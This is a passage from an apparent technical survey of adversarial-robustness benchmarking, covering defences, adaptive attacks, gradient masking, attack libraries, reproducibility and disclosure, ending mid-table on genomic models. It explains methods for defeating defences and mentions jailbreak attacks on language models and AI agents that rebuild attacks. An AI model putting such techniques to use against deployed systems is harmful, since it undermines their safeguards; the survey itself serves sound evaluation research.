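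FreeLB adapts adversarial training to language models by perturbing the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its tokens. Ordinary PGD training updates the weights using only the final perturbation, whereas FreeLB also uses the weight gradients from the intermediate steps, which the same passes can supply with almost no extra computation. A DNA model trained on perturbed embeddings may still be vulnerable to letter swaps in its input.

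ADFAR trains a language model to detect altered sentences as well as perform its main task. When the model flags a sentence, ADFAR randomly replaces some of the words with synonyms and then classifies the result. It replaces rare words more often because word-substitution attacks tend to introduce them. GenoArmory tests both FreeLB and ADFAR on DNA models, although ADFAR's random replacements could damage a motif.

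A pure detector rejects inputs that look suspicious. An attack succeeds only if the detector accepts the altered input and the model gets it wrong. A detector that rejects everything would withstand every attack, so the benchmark must also report how many unaltered inputs each detector rejects.

Cleaning methods blur, compress or coarsen the input. They need no retraining, which makes them attractive when many applications share one model with fixed weights.

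Randomized smoothing is the best-known certified method for large models. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 1, p_A = 0.975 and p_B = 0.025, R is 0.49. This is a straight-line distance over all pixel values together. An attacker who changes every value in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels equally could change each by only about 0.3/255, far less than the common limit of 8/255. The developer also has to estimate the probabilities from a sample, so the certificate holds only with a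 chosen level of confidence.

### What each defence costs

Benchmarks should report clean accuracy, training compute and inference time beside robust accuracy.

| Defence | Extra training | Extra work for each prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training, FreeLB | Several passes per update | None |
| ADFAR | A second task, with altered examples | Another pass for flagged inputs |
| Separate detector | Training the detector | One pass through the detector |
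| Input cleaning | Usually none | The cleaning step, which is slow if it uses a neural network |
| Randomized smoothing | Often retraining with noise | Hundreds or thousands of passes |

The accuracy lost on unattacked images can help readers choose between defences that perform similarly under attack. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of cleaning images for DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model. Two of them kept classification accuracy at about 79.5% under the strongest attack. One, a diffusion model that removes heavy noise, lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 94.9% to 80.6%. The other, which coarsely rounds colours and then blurs the image, lowered it only to 90.8%.

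### Attacking the defended model

The central rule is to run the attack again on the defended model, because reusing adversarial examples made for the undefended model tests only whether they transfer.

In Belousov and colleagues' tests on an image-retrieval task, DINOv2 scored 84.5% on clean images and 0.5% under PGD. Mirroring each attacked image from left to right before giving it to the model raised the score to 82.0%. But mirroring would give almost no protection against an attacker who knew about it, because they could compute the perturbation for the mirrored image and then flip it back.

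The tabular models in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* show the same effect. TabPFNv2, one of the two foundation models tested, classifies a loan by comparing it with a context of up to 10,000 labelled loans. When the attacker used the model's exact context, robust accuracy was 9.2%. When the attacker's copy of the model used a different sample of loans from the same training data, robust accuracy averaged 32.6%. There is no reason to think either context is more robust, so a "defence" that only swapped one random context for another would appear to gain 23 points if the evaluator reused adversarial examples made with the old context.

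An evaluator should at least rerun the same attack, but this is not enough because the defence may stop only that attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) called for an adaptive attack on every proposed defence. The attacker designs this attack after the defence is final, with full knowledge of the defence and within the threat model. If the developer then changes the defence, the attacker has to adapt the attack to the new version.

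The present, stricter form of the rule goes back to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). By then nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of them already tested adaptively, and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one with existing techniques. A common mistake in the earlier evaluations was to reuse an adaptive attack built for a previous defence.

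They advise keeping the attack simple and attacking the whole defence, including any step that processes the input. The loss must also be a good proxy for success, or even a perfect optimiser may find an input that doesn't fool the model. Against a detector, for example, they recommend making the altered input's internal representation match that of a natural input from another class, so that both the classifier and the detector treat it as that natural input.

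Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. A benchmark therefore needs to include adversarial training alone as a separate entry. Otherwise, readers may credit the added defence with robustness that it reduced.

Language models have the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that published defences were far weaker under adaptive testing than their original evaluations had suggested.

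### How gradient masking produces false gains

Suppose a cleaning step rounds every pixel to 0, 0.5 or 1. Pixels at 0.60 and 0.61 both become 0.5, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero. PGD therefore leaves the image unchanged, and the benchmark records the clean accuracy as robust accuracy. Yet rounding amplifies small changes near a threshold. Raising a pixel from 0.74 to 0.75 changes its rounded value from 0.5 to 1.

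An adaptive attack gets around a defence that rounds pixel values by approximating the gradient. It rounds the pixels as usual when computing the model's output, but computes the gradient as if rounding left them unchanged. Against a randomised defence, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws, because the gradient from one draw may not help against the next.

Some defences mask gradients by design. One of the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues broke keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A slight change in the input changes which activations are kept, so the output jumps, and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the output nearby.

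Masking can also occur in an undefended model. On the phishing data, the tabular foundation model TabICL kept 82.9% accuracy under the gradient attack CAPGD but only 20.2% under CAA, which adds a genetic search. For TabPFNv2 on the same data, the reported accuracy under CAPGD fell from 91.2% in an earlier version of the study to 47.6% in the latest, while accuracy under CAA changed little (26.5% and 25.2%). This suggests that CAPGD probably worked badly in the earlier version's tests.

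### Hardening tabular foundation models

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* compares TabPFNv2 and TabICL with seven specialised models: five neural networks and two tree-based models. With no defence applied, the CAA attack left the two foundation models with 9.0% and 10.2% robust accuracy on the loan data, while STG, the most robust specialised model, kept 52.6%.

The study then tested two ways of hardening the foundation models. The first, ordinary adversarial training of the weights, helped little. Even with CAA as the training attack, TabPFNv2 rose only from 9.0% to 12.0% on the loan data. With CAPGD, TabICL fell from 10.2% to 4.3%.

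The second, adversarial in-context learning (AICL), leaves the weights alone and alters the context C instead:

min over C′ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of J(f_θ(x′ | C′), y) ]

The algorithm splits the context into five parts and attacks each part in turn, using the other four as context. It puts the altered rows back with their correct labels and repeats the process for up to 20 rounds. Each attack starts from the original row, so the changes don't build up. It then keeps the context that is most robust on a separate validation set.

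The table shows accuracy under CAA.

| Model and training | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabPFNv2, no defence | 9.0% | 25.2% | 30.8% |
| TabPFNv2, AICL with CAPGD | 14.7% | 25.9% | 42.5% |
| TabPFNv2, AICL with CAA | 41.2% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| TabICL, no defence | 10.2% | 20.2% | 30.5% |
| TabICL, AICL with CAPGD | 20.8% | 31.0% | 50.3% |
| TabICL, AICL with CAA | 39.6% | 75.6% | 54.7% |
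| TabTransformer, adversarially trained | 69.9% | 52.9% | 65.2% |
| STG, adversarially trained | 13.4% | 89.8% | 45.1% |

The choice of test attack strongly affects these results. On the phishing data, AICL with CAPGD raised TabPFNv2's accuracy under CAPGD from 47.6% to 94.7%, but its accuracy under CAA only from 25.2% to 25.9%. An evaluator who reran only the training attack would have reported almost complete protection. There was a similar gap on a fourth dataset, of home-loan applicants, where TabPFNv2 with the same defence kept 67.9% accuracy under CAPGD but only 7.4% under CAA.

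The hardening attacks used a budget of ε = 0.3 and the test attacks ε = 0.5, so the test includes changes larger than any used in training. The comparison is fair as long as all the hardened models share both budgets, but the result can't distinguish a defence that failed from one that worked only up to 0.3. Plotting robust accuracy for ε from 0 to 0.5 would show the difference.

The comparison with adversarially trained specialised models is much less clear. On the loan data, STG scores 81.5% in the earlier version of the study but 13.4% in the latest, where the best specialised model is TabTransformer at 69.9%.

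The accuracy measure may explain much of this instability, because it counts only rows of the positive class, which in the loan data are unpaid loans. A model that predicts default for every loan would score 100% with or without an attack. TabNet gave every applicant in the home-loan data the same label and scored 100%, while on the other loan data it never predicted default and scored zero. STG recognised 66.0% of unaltered defaults without a defence, 82.6% after adversarial training in the earlier version and 16.7% in the latest. Training seems to have changed how readily STG predicts default, and its robust accuracy changed in the same direction.

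AICL's gain looks more reliable. With CAA as the training attack, TabPFNv2 recognised 60.8% of the defaults in the whole test set, up from 60.1%, and its overall accuracy fell only from 68.1% to 67.5%. The model therefore didn't become more robust simply by predicting default more often.

The comparison was still unequal. The specialised models could train on about 915,000 loans, while the foundation models had 10,000 in their context. But the foundation models achieved their best results after hardening with CAA, whereas the specialised models apparently trained against a weaker gradient attack.

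The researchers reran CAA on the hardened models, which meets the minimum requirement, but they didn't design an attack for the altered contexts. CAA is also not the strongest attack on these models. In the earlier version, examples made for the specialised model VIME lowered TabPFNv2's accuracy on loans to 5.5%, below the 7.5% from attacking it directly. A longer search or a better transfer attack could therefore lower the hardened model's 41.2%.

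Computing time is a weak reason to skip such tests. CAA takes about an hour on one graphics card to attack a foundation model. Hardening TabPFNv2 with CAPGD took about two hours on the loan data and nearly six on the intensive-care data, and training the weights took roughly as long.

### A medical model trained to resist attack

In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) applied adversarial training to Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that answers questions about images. They used almost 89,000 image-question pairs covering eight kinds of medical imaging. One version of the model answers directly, and the other writes out its reasoning first. They trained both versions on correct answers, then used reinforcement learning to improve the second version's reasoning. Both stages included PGD attacks.

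| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, direct answer | 95.43% | 26.07% |
| Ordinary, with reasoning | 94.25% | 25.14% |
| Adversarial, direct answer | 92.77% | 82.27% |
| Adversarial, with reasoning | 91.47% | 84.45% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about three points and took 1,536 hours on 16 graphics cards, a third longer than ordinary training. If the robustness gain is real, it is well worth the lost accuracy and extra training time.

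Whether the gain is real depends on the test attack, which the paper describes only partly. It gives the settings of the training attack (five steps and a limit of 0.01 on changes to the embeddings) but not the budget or number of steps of the test attack on the images. The formulas imply that Pramana and colleagues computed PGD separately on each model, so they seem to have rerun the attack rather than tested whether it transfers between models.

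The attack may also have been weak. If most questions have four options, the ordinary models' accuracy of roughly 25% is no better than guessing. A successful attack should push accuracy well below that, because it steers the model towards wrong answers. In Belousov and colleagues' study, for example, PGD reduced DINOv2's accuracy to zero.

Pramana and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes the model more robust, since the version with reasoning did about two points better under attack. The difference could also be due to PGD working less well on that version. Gradients don't pass through the words the model generates, so PGD has to assume some fixed reasoning text, and the model may write something different once the image has changed. Pramana and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test adaptive attacks on the reasoning. They also present randomized smoothing as a second layer of protection,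 but they report no certified accuracy and say that computing it still takes a lot of computation for large models.

### Dithering as a defence

The colour rounding that did well on DINOv2 is a form of Floyd–Steinberg dithering, an old technique for showing images with few colours. It goes through the image pixel by pixel, rounds each colour value to the nearest of K levels and passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels it hasn't reached yet. Setting K to 2 removes too much of the image, while setting it to 20 leaves most of the attack in place. Belousov and colleagues found that three to five levels followed by a blur worked best.

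Belousov and colleagues' main tests used perturbations of up to 3/255 per pixel, computed for the undefended model. The attacks included PGD and SIA, which was the strongest. SIA averages gradients over randomly resized, rotated and otherwise altered copies of the image, so that the perturbation survives such processing. They then added an informed version of SIA that takes the dithering into account.

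| Cleaning step | Clean | PGD, uninformed | SIA, uninformed | SIA, informed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.89% | 0.00% | 0.39% | Not applicable |
| Blur alone | 90.83% | 88.60% | 69.72% | 67.37% |
| Dithering, K = 3 | 91.74% | 87.81% | 75.23% | 69.33% |
| Dithering, K = 3, and blur | 90.83% | 88.99% | 79.55% | 77.33% |

The first two attack columns are transfer tests. Under PGD, the blur alone did almost as well as the full defence. The last column, the informed attack, is closer to what the rule requires. This attack rounds the image while it computes the perturbation, either at every step or half the time, and approximates the gradient as described above. Belousov and colleagues tried ten settings and reported the most damaging one. They conclude from the drop of only about two points that the defence withstands an adaptive attacker.

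That conclusion goes too far, because their description of the informed attack includes the rounding but not the blur. A blur has an exact gradient, so a proper adaptive attack on it is easy to write and would probably do far more damage than the two points recorded in the row for blur alone.

The informed attack's results were also suspicious. When it rounded at every step to three levels, the same number as the defence, the defended model kept 89.91% accuracy, close to its clean score, although an attack that includes more of the defence should be stronger. Belousov and colleagues explain that constant rounding restricts the search too much, and report that it even raised the undefended model's accuracy from 0.39% to 91.61%. Failure of an attack is not evidence that a defence works if the attack also fails on an undefended model. A better test would include both the dithering and the blur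 in the attack, approximate only the gradient of the dithering, and first confirm that the attack succeeds when the budget is large.

### Can adaptive attacks be standardised?

Adaptive attacks are hard to fit into a benchmark. Tramèr and colleagues argue that they cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. A defence that nobody examined closely can therefore rank above a better one that an expert spent weeks trying to break. Developers who test their own defences also have little reason to look for weaknesses.

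The usual reply is that a fixed attack suite can serve as a minimum test. The benchmark runs the same attacks from scratch on every defended model, so the figures are comparable, and publishes the result of any adaptive attack in a second column. If both use the same perturbation set, readers should use the lower figure. This rule is sensible as long as nobody treats a good score on the fixed suite as evidence that the defence works.

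AutoAttack, a fixed suite of attacks, misses many more adversarial examples on some defences than on others. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) broke known adaptive attacks down into reusable parts and used a program to search for the best combination against each defence. On 10 of 24 defended models, the program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the other 14 it did about as well or better.

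AI agents may automate attacks further. The agents in *AutoAdvExBench* read a defence's paper and code and write their own attack. The strongest group of agents together broke 87% of defences that teachers had rewritten as exercises, but only 37% of those in researchers' original code. These agents used models including Claude Opus 4, from 2025, and newer models would probably do better. A benchmark could even out the effort by giving the same agent the same compute budget against every defence, although a human expert might still break a defence that the agent could not.

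## Shared code, equal compute and reproducible results

Two laboratories can run an attack of the same name on the same model and get different results because they used different software libraries. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues measured the size of this effect by running 102 implementations of about 20 gradient attacks on image classifiers under the same rules. The implementations came from six public libraries and from the attack inventors' own code.

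### How AttackBench runs an attack

Cinà and colleagues attacked five classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and four for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. They ran only 35 of the implementations on ImageNet because it takes more computation. They report 815 experiments in total, but the runs they itemise (102 implementations on five models and 35 on four) add up to 650.

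AttackBench limits each attack to 2,000 passes per image, counting forward and backward passes together. A forward pass computes the model's output and a backward pass computes a gradient, so an attack that needs one of each per step gets 1,000 steps. AttackBench enforces the limit with a wrapper, software that relays every request to the model and counts it. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, which stops the attack from making progress without crashing it. The wrapper also saves the best altered image so far, because some implementations return their last attempt even if an earlier one was better. Nobody has to edit the attack's own code, so the benchmark can't introduce new bugs into it.

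An attack such as APGD needs a fixed perturbation budget ε, so AttackBench searches for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds. It doubles ε after each failure or halves it after each success until both outcomes have occurred, then bisects the range between them. Each image gets ten trials, which share the 2,000 passes.

### The optimality score

Every attack a thus produces a distance dᵢ for each image i, which is the size of the smallest successful change it found, or infinity if it never succeeds. These distances give a robustness curve, and A_a is the area under that curve up to a maximum budget ε₀. A stronger attack gives a smaller area, but the area also depends on the model, since an accurate and robust model keeps it large whichever attack is used.

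AttackBench therefore compares each attack with the best result from all of them. For every image, it takes the smallest distance that any attack found, d*ᵢ, and computes the area A* from these. It sets ε₀ to the smallest budget at which this combined attack fools the model on every image. An attack that never succeeds would leave an area of ρε₀, where ρ is clean accuracy. The optimality score is

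optimality = (ρε₀ − A_a) / (ρε₀ − A*)

It is 100% if the attack matches the best distance on every image and 0% if it never succeeds below ε₀. Because the area is an average of capped distances, the score can also be written as a sum over the images that the model classifies correctly:

optimality = Σ max(ε₀ − dᵢ, 0) / Σ (ε₀ − d*ᵢ)

Each image counts for the amount by which the attack undercuts ε₀. Here is an invented example with four images and two attacks, where ε₀ is 4:

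| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Optimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack A | 1 | 2 | 4 | Fails | 5/6 = 83% |
| Attack B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4/6 = 67% |
| Best of both | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6/6 = 100% |

Attack A scores higher even though it fails on one image and B succeeds on all four. The score rewards small changes, so it is not a success rate.

The optimality score is also sensitive to the most robust image, which determines ε₀. If attack B needed a change of 40 instead of 4 on the fourth image, A would score 99% and B 98%, and the gap between them would shrink from 17 points to one. Optimality scores from different models are therefore not on quite the same scale, although AttackBench averages them to rank the attacks.

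### One attack, several scores

The libraries differed most on APGD. The table shows its average optimality under three distance measures: the sum of all pixel changes (ℓ₁), the straight-line distance (ℓ₂) and the largest change to any pixel (ℓ∞). AdvLib and ART (the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) are public libraries.

| Dataset and distance | Better version | Worse version | Difference in the code |
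| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₁ | Original and AdvLib, 90.9% | ART, about 26% | One random start or five |
| ImageNet, ℓ₂ | AdvLib, 95.9% | Original, 36.2% | Default loss |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | AdvLib, 97.0% | Original, 39.1% | Default loss |

With five random starts, ART's version spends more passes at each value of ε, so it uses up its passes before it can try smaller values. Its success rate with unlimited ε was 98.8%, against 100% for the original, so a tester who checked only whether the attack eventually works would hardly notice a problem. The 26% applies to ART's default settings under a limit of 2,000 passes and doesn't show that its version of the algorithm is wrong. Rerunning it with one start would be an easy way to check.

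On ImageNet, the attack's original code was weaker than AdvLib's version. The original used cross-entropy loss by default and AdvLib used DLR loss, so using the original code doesn't guarantee the strongest attack either.

Other implementations crashed. The original code for the BB attack stops unless its starting points fool the model on every image. TorchAttacks' version of DeepFool and Foolbox's version of FMN, two attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the model, can both try to read past the end of a list.

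No implementation reached 100% optimality on average, and the best attack depended on the distance measure. The σ-zero attack led when the budget counted changed pixels, and DDN led for straight-line distance. APGD and PDPGD were near the top for the other two measures.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) points out that such differences could have legal consequences, because the European AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust. A developer could pass a robustness test, even unintentionally, by using a library with weak defaults.

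### What equal compute means

Attacks that use the same number of passes can take different amounts of computing time. On CIFAR-10 with straight-line distance, DDN and APGD both had an optimality of 92.9%. DDN used 1,996 passes and took 278 seconds, while APGD used 1,530 passes and took 709 seconds. Passes are the better unit for a published limit because they don't depend on the hardware, but computing time matters to anyone deciding whether they have time to run the benchmark.

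An attack may also use fewer passes than its limit allows. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, AutoAttack's average under ℓ∞ ranged from 192 passes per image on one test model to 6,691 on another. AutoAttack stops at the first success, so it uses fewer passes on fragile models than on robust ones. This difference is fair as long as every image could have received the full number of passes, and a benchmark should report both the limit and the average number used.

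The attack packages in the same study come in sizes of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes, and each size extends the one before. A tester can run the smallest first and stop if the new model's robustness curve is already below an established model's curve from 12,000 passes, because further attacks can only lower it. Tripling the passes raised the average optimality on new models by only 0.3 to 1.1 points, depending on the norm (ℓ₁, ℓ₂ or ℓ∞), so the smallest package already finds most of what the largest one finds. This holds only relative to the attacks in the pool, all of which use gradients.

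Other kinds of data need their own limits on model calls. The greedy attack on DNA described earlier needs up to 4,470 calls for five swaps. With AttackBench's limit of 2,000, it would run out of calls while searching for the third swap, and the model would look more robust to larger edits than it is. The benchmark's designers should choose a limit by testing higher values on a few models until the results stop changing.

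For attacks on language models, the toolbox *AdversariaLLM* (2025) records the number of queries, elapsed time and arithmetic operations. It also separates the compute used to find a prompt from the compute used to sample answers to it. An attack that sends thousands of slightly altered prompts uses almost all its compute on sampling, while a gradient attack uses almost all of it on the search. The same separation would be useful for generative DNA models.

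AttackBench covers only gradient attacks on image models, and *Adversarial Frontiers* also tests only image classifiers. A related benchmark, TransferBench, tests transfer attacks that use several models at once, with equal query budgets in 16 scenarios. Brau and colleagues (2025) used it to show that existing methods failed in the harder scenarios and that refining an attack by querying the target helped little or not at all. A version of AttackBench for DNA or tabular data could keep the wrapper and the score but would have to count a distance only if the altered input is valid. Otherwise an attack that produces invalid inputs would set the best distance, and every attack that produces only valid ones would look poor.

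### The DEEPSEC case

Shared code makes results consistent, but if the code is flawed, everyone who uses it gets the same wrong answer. The best-known case is DEEPSEC, which its developers presented in 2019 as a uniform platform for comparing 16 attacks and 13 defences on image classifiers. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, examined four of the attacks and one of the defences and found a significant flaw in each.

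DEEPSEC reported that FGSM succeeded on 30.4% of handwritten digits, but Carlini's implementation reached 66% on the same model. For JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels, DEEPSEC reported 76%, while the official code reached 95%. DEEPSEC also reported 82.4% for PGD, where earlier work had found 100%, though this comparison is weaker evidence than a rerun on the same model.

DEEPSEC evaluated adversarial training with PGD as a defence, but it used a network that was too small, trained it on unaltered images as well as adversarial ones, and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. It then concluded that a weaker form of adversarial training worked better.

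Some results should have alerted the developers to a problem. In one test, an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 0.6 succeeded less often than one limited to 0.2. In another, a simple attack had a higher success rate than its improved version, but the two were tested on different numbers of images. The simple attack fooled the model on about 52 of 134 images (39%), and the improved one on 163 of 1,000 (16.3%).

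The platform also computed its attacks on an undefended model and replayed them on the defended ones, which tests only whether the attacks transfer. Carlini advised readers to disregard the platform's main comparisons for any other purpose. He also advised anyone who rewrites an attack to compare the new version with existing code before publishing results. DEEPSEC's developers hadn't done this, even though correct code was freely available.

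AI agents now make rewriting attacks much faster. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used agents to turn 30 published attacks on language models into working code, in 28 minutes each on average, and compared the success rates with those in the original papers. The average absolute difference was 5.7 percentage points, and individual results ranged from 16 points below the original to 20 above. Differences in opposite directions largely cancelled out, so the average signed difference was only 0.26 points.

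Even the 0.26 is hard to interpret. When a rewritten attack fell more than 10 points short of the published rate, Fang and colleagues had another agent look for the error and kept the new version if it did at least as well. Attacks that exceeded the published rate did not get this check, although an unexpectedly high rate can also come from a bug.

### What belongs to a fine-tuned model

When a benchmark tests attacks on a fine-tuned model, the original model's name and the training recipe do not fully identify the target, because repeating the recipe with another random seed, or even on other hardware, can produce different weights. Researchers should publish the exact weights they attacked (the checkpoint) and state whether these come from the last training step or the step that did best on validation data. This is easy with LoRA, because the added weights are a small file that others can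 combine with the right version of the original model.

The tokenizer is also part of the target, and how the code handles it can greatly affect an attack's measured success rate. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) describes a gradient attack on the language model Llama 2 that succeeded on 63% of requests when the code mishandled a single white-space token and on 91% when it handled the token correctly, with the same model and attack algorithm.

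Errors can also make an attack look too strong. In both language and DNA models, an attack that swaps tokens directly can produce a token sequence that no text would produce. Earlier toolboxes checked only the attacker's part of the text, so they missed tokens that merge across its edges. *AdversariaLLM* checks the whole conversation. In 3,000 attack runs, it rejected another 2% of the candidates, and 94% of the runs contained at least one such candidate. A DNA benchmark that edits letters and then retokenizes the sequence avoids the problem.

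Preprocessing can change the meaning of the perturbation budget. A CT scanner measures density on a scale of several thousand units, and software usually converts part of that scale, called a window, to 256 grey levels. A limit of 8/255 allows a change of about 13 units with a typical soft-tissue window of 400 units, but about 47 with a typical lung window of 1,500. Two hospitals that both report ε = 8/255 may therefore have allowed very different changes to the measurement.

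Preprocessing causes similar problems for sequences and time series. If the software cuts every DNA sequence after 300 letters, an edit to letter 310 never reaches the model, and an attack that puts its edits there will make the model look robust. If a forecasting model rescales each series by its own mean and spread, the attack can change those too. The benchmark has to specify whether the attacker alters the data before or after preprocessing. Altering it before is usually more realistic, because an outsider can rarely access the numbers inside the software.

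### When the data can't be shared

Hospitals often can't publish the scans or records they used for a test. AttackBench has a partial solution. Sharing its photographs might break their licences, so Cinà and colleagues store a hash of each one, which is a short code computed from the file. Anyone who has the image can recompute the hash to confirm that it is the same file, but nobody can reconstruct the image from the hash.

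Hashes are less safe for simple records. A row with ten yes-or-no answers has only 1,024 possible versions, so an outsider could hash them all and find out which one belongs to a patient. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret known only to approved users.

Even a safe hash lets outsiders confirm only which data the benchmark used. To recompute the score, they need the data or help from someone who has it. One option is to send the benchmark to the hospital as a sealed software package, run it there and return only the result for each case. A second team inside the hospital can then repeat the run. Another option is to use a research database open to people who sign a data agreement, and to publish each alteration as a difference from the original, which approved users can apply to their own copy. These differences can leak information, because "change letter 7 from A to C" reveals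 that the patient's seventh letter is A.

Fine-tuned weights may also have memorised parts of the training data, so a hospital may be unwilling to release them. It would be misleading to call a benchmark that relies on withheld weights fully reproducible, but it can include a smaller public dataset on which outsiders can repeat every step.

### Hosted models and judges

A company can change or withdraw a hosted judge just as it can a hosted model. Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge every answer in their standard comparison of ten models, so nobody can extend that comparison with the same judge once OpenAI stops offering the version they used.

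Saving every answer partly solves the problem, because if a judge disappears, another can score the old answers together with the new ones. A human-labelled sample can show how the two judges differ. A judge with public weights is safer, provided it is accurate enough. For a hosted target, the evaluator can also resend a fixed set of inputs from time to time. If the answers differ from the earlier ones by more than the normal variation between repeated runs, the old robustness figures no longer apply to the current system.

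An evaluator should also record the settings used to run the model. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the system prompt, temperature and maximum answer length as part of the configuration that a success rate describes. *AdversariaLLM* warns that some chat templates, which wrap the user's message before the model reads it, insert the current date, so the same test sends a different input on a different day. The toolbox therefore stores the full sequence of tokens that the model received.

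Running a model locally doesn't remove every difference between runs. With standard software, Llama 3.1 8B's answer to a prompt processed together with others of different lengths matched its answer to the same prompt processed alone only 19% of the time. Corrected software raised this to 71%. Classifiers should be more stable because they give one label instead of a long text. But an attack that looks for the smallest successful change produces inputs that are only just misclassified, and a rounding difference on another machine may be enough to restore the correct label. The benchmark can test each adversarial example on a second machine and flag those that no longer work.

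### What a release has to contain

An outsider should be able to recompute the published score without asking for missing files. The table lists what they need.

| Item | Why an outsider needs it |
| --- | --- |
| Test inputs with labels, or hashes and a way to request access | To use the same cases |
| The model's answer to every unaltered input | To recompute clean accuracy and any success rate |
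| The outcome of every attack on every input | To combine attacks and compare models input by input |
| The adversarial examples | To confirm the failures and check that the inputs are valid |
| Fine-tuned weights, tokenizer and preprocessing code | To test the same target |
| Attack code, all settings and random seeds | To repeat the search |
| Both budgets, and the passes used on each input | To see whether an attack stopped early |
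| Software versions and hardware | To explain small differences |
| For generated answers, the full text, the judge's version and its instructions | To judge the answers again |
| The script that turns outcomes into the final score | To find errors in the arithmetic |

AttackBench publishes a file for each attack with the hashed inputs, the distances, the passes used and the running time. Researchers can add a new attack to the ranking by submitting such a file, without rerunning the old ones. But a distance alone doesn't prove that the altered image exists or fools the model, so a submission should include the adversarial examples, at least for a random sample chosen by the organisers.

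Checking these examples takes far less compute than repeating the attack. With 1,000 inputs and a limit of 2,000 passes per input, repeating an attack can take two million passes, while confirming its successes takes at most 1,000. The outsider also measures the size of each change and applies the validity rules. If every attack on an input failed, there is no such example to check, so the outsider has to rely on the code, seeds and records of passes, or run a stronger attack.

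The format of the saved files also affects whether an attack can be reproduced. The attack on the weather model GenCast added noise of at most 0.25% of the usual background error. If that error is 1 degree, the noise is at most 0.0025 degrees. Storing temperatures near 288 kelvin as 16-bit numbers rounds them to the nearest quarter of a degree, which would erase the attack.

### When to hold attack material back

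Most adversarial examples for a promoter classifier or a loan model are safe to publish, because they show a weakness in one research model and are of little use to anyone else. The risk is higher if the material works on a deployed system, if it works on many inputs or models without further effort, or if it makes a generative model produce something dangerous. The noise pattern that Wang and colleagues computed for pathology models meets the second condition. A prompt that makes a DNA model design part of a pathogen would meet the third, and the model's output may be more dangerous than the prompt.

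Withholding material also prevents outsiders from checking the results and developers from testing their repairs. *JailbreakBench*, an open benchmark for attacks on language models, publishes a growing collection of working attack prompts. Its creators considered the ethics and expected the benefits to outweigh the harm. That judgement is reasonable for prompts that mostly produce text available elsewhere, but it doesn't necessarily apply to biology.

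A common remedy is to notify the developer before publication. Software security researchers often allow about 90 days for a fix. This works well for a hosted model because the company can update it for all users at once, but after the fix nobody can reproduce the original result on the live system. It works less well for public weights because people who have already downloaded them may never install a new version. A small academic group may also have nobody to handle reports.

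Controlled access is the main alternative. Benchmark developers publish the scores, validity rules and harmless examples, and give the rest to researchers who identify themselves and accept conditions. They can also publish a hash of the withheld files so that later readers can confirm the files have not changed. Someone independent of the developers should decide who gets access, because the developers could otherwise keep out their critics.

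Keeping only the code private offers less protection than it used to. Eight of the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues' agents rebuilt had no official code, so the agents worked from the papers alone. If a method is too dangerous to release, researchers may also have to leave key steps out of the paper. When an attack targets public weights and any specialist could devise it in an afternoon, withholding it mainly hinders people trying to check the benchmark.

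## Genomic models as a worked case

GenoArmory has most of the parts that a robustness benchmark for DNA models needs, and its release is fairly complete. Anyone can install it as a Python package, download the fine-tuned models and adversarial examples, and add an attack or a defence. Luo and colleagues also shared their findings with the developers of the models they tested, and report the result of every attack on every dataset. Readers can check the benchmark's main conclusions against these results, and several don't hold up.

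### Five models and four attacks

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 26 two-class datasets. Ten datasets cover histones (the proteins that DNA winds around) and the chemical marks on them. Six are for predicting whether a sequence is a promoter, and ten are for predicting whether a transcription factor (a protein that controls genes) binds to it.

Of the four attacks, BERT-Attack and TextFooler come from text and PGD from images. The fourth, *FIMBA* (2024), comes from genomics, but its developers tested it on gene-expression data, which are numbers that record how active each gene is. FIMBA finds the features that matter most to a model's decision and moves them part of the way towards their values in another example, a step with no direct equivalent for DNA letters. It had the lowest average success rate of the four, and Luo and colleagues suggest that limitations of its released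 code may be the reason.

The table shows attack success rates (ASR) averaged over the 26 datasets. Luo and colleagues define ASR as the relative drop in accuracy. NT and NT2 are two versions of the Nucleotide Transformer model.

| | DNABERT-2 | NT | NT2 | GenomeOcean | HyenaDNA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
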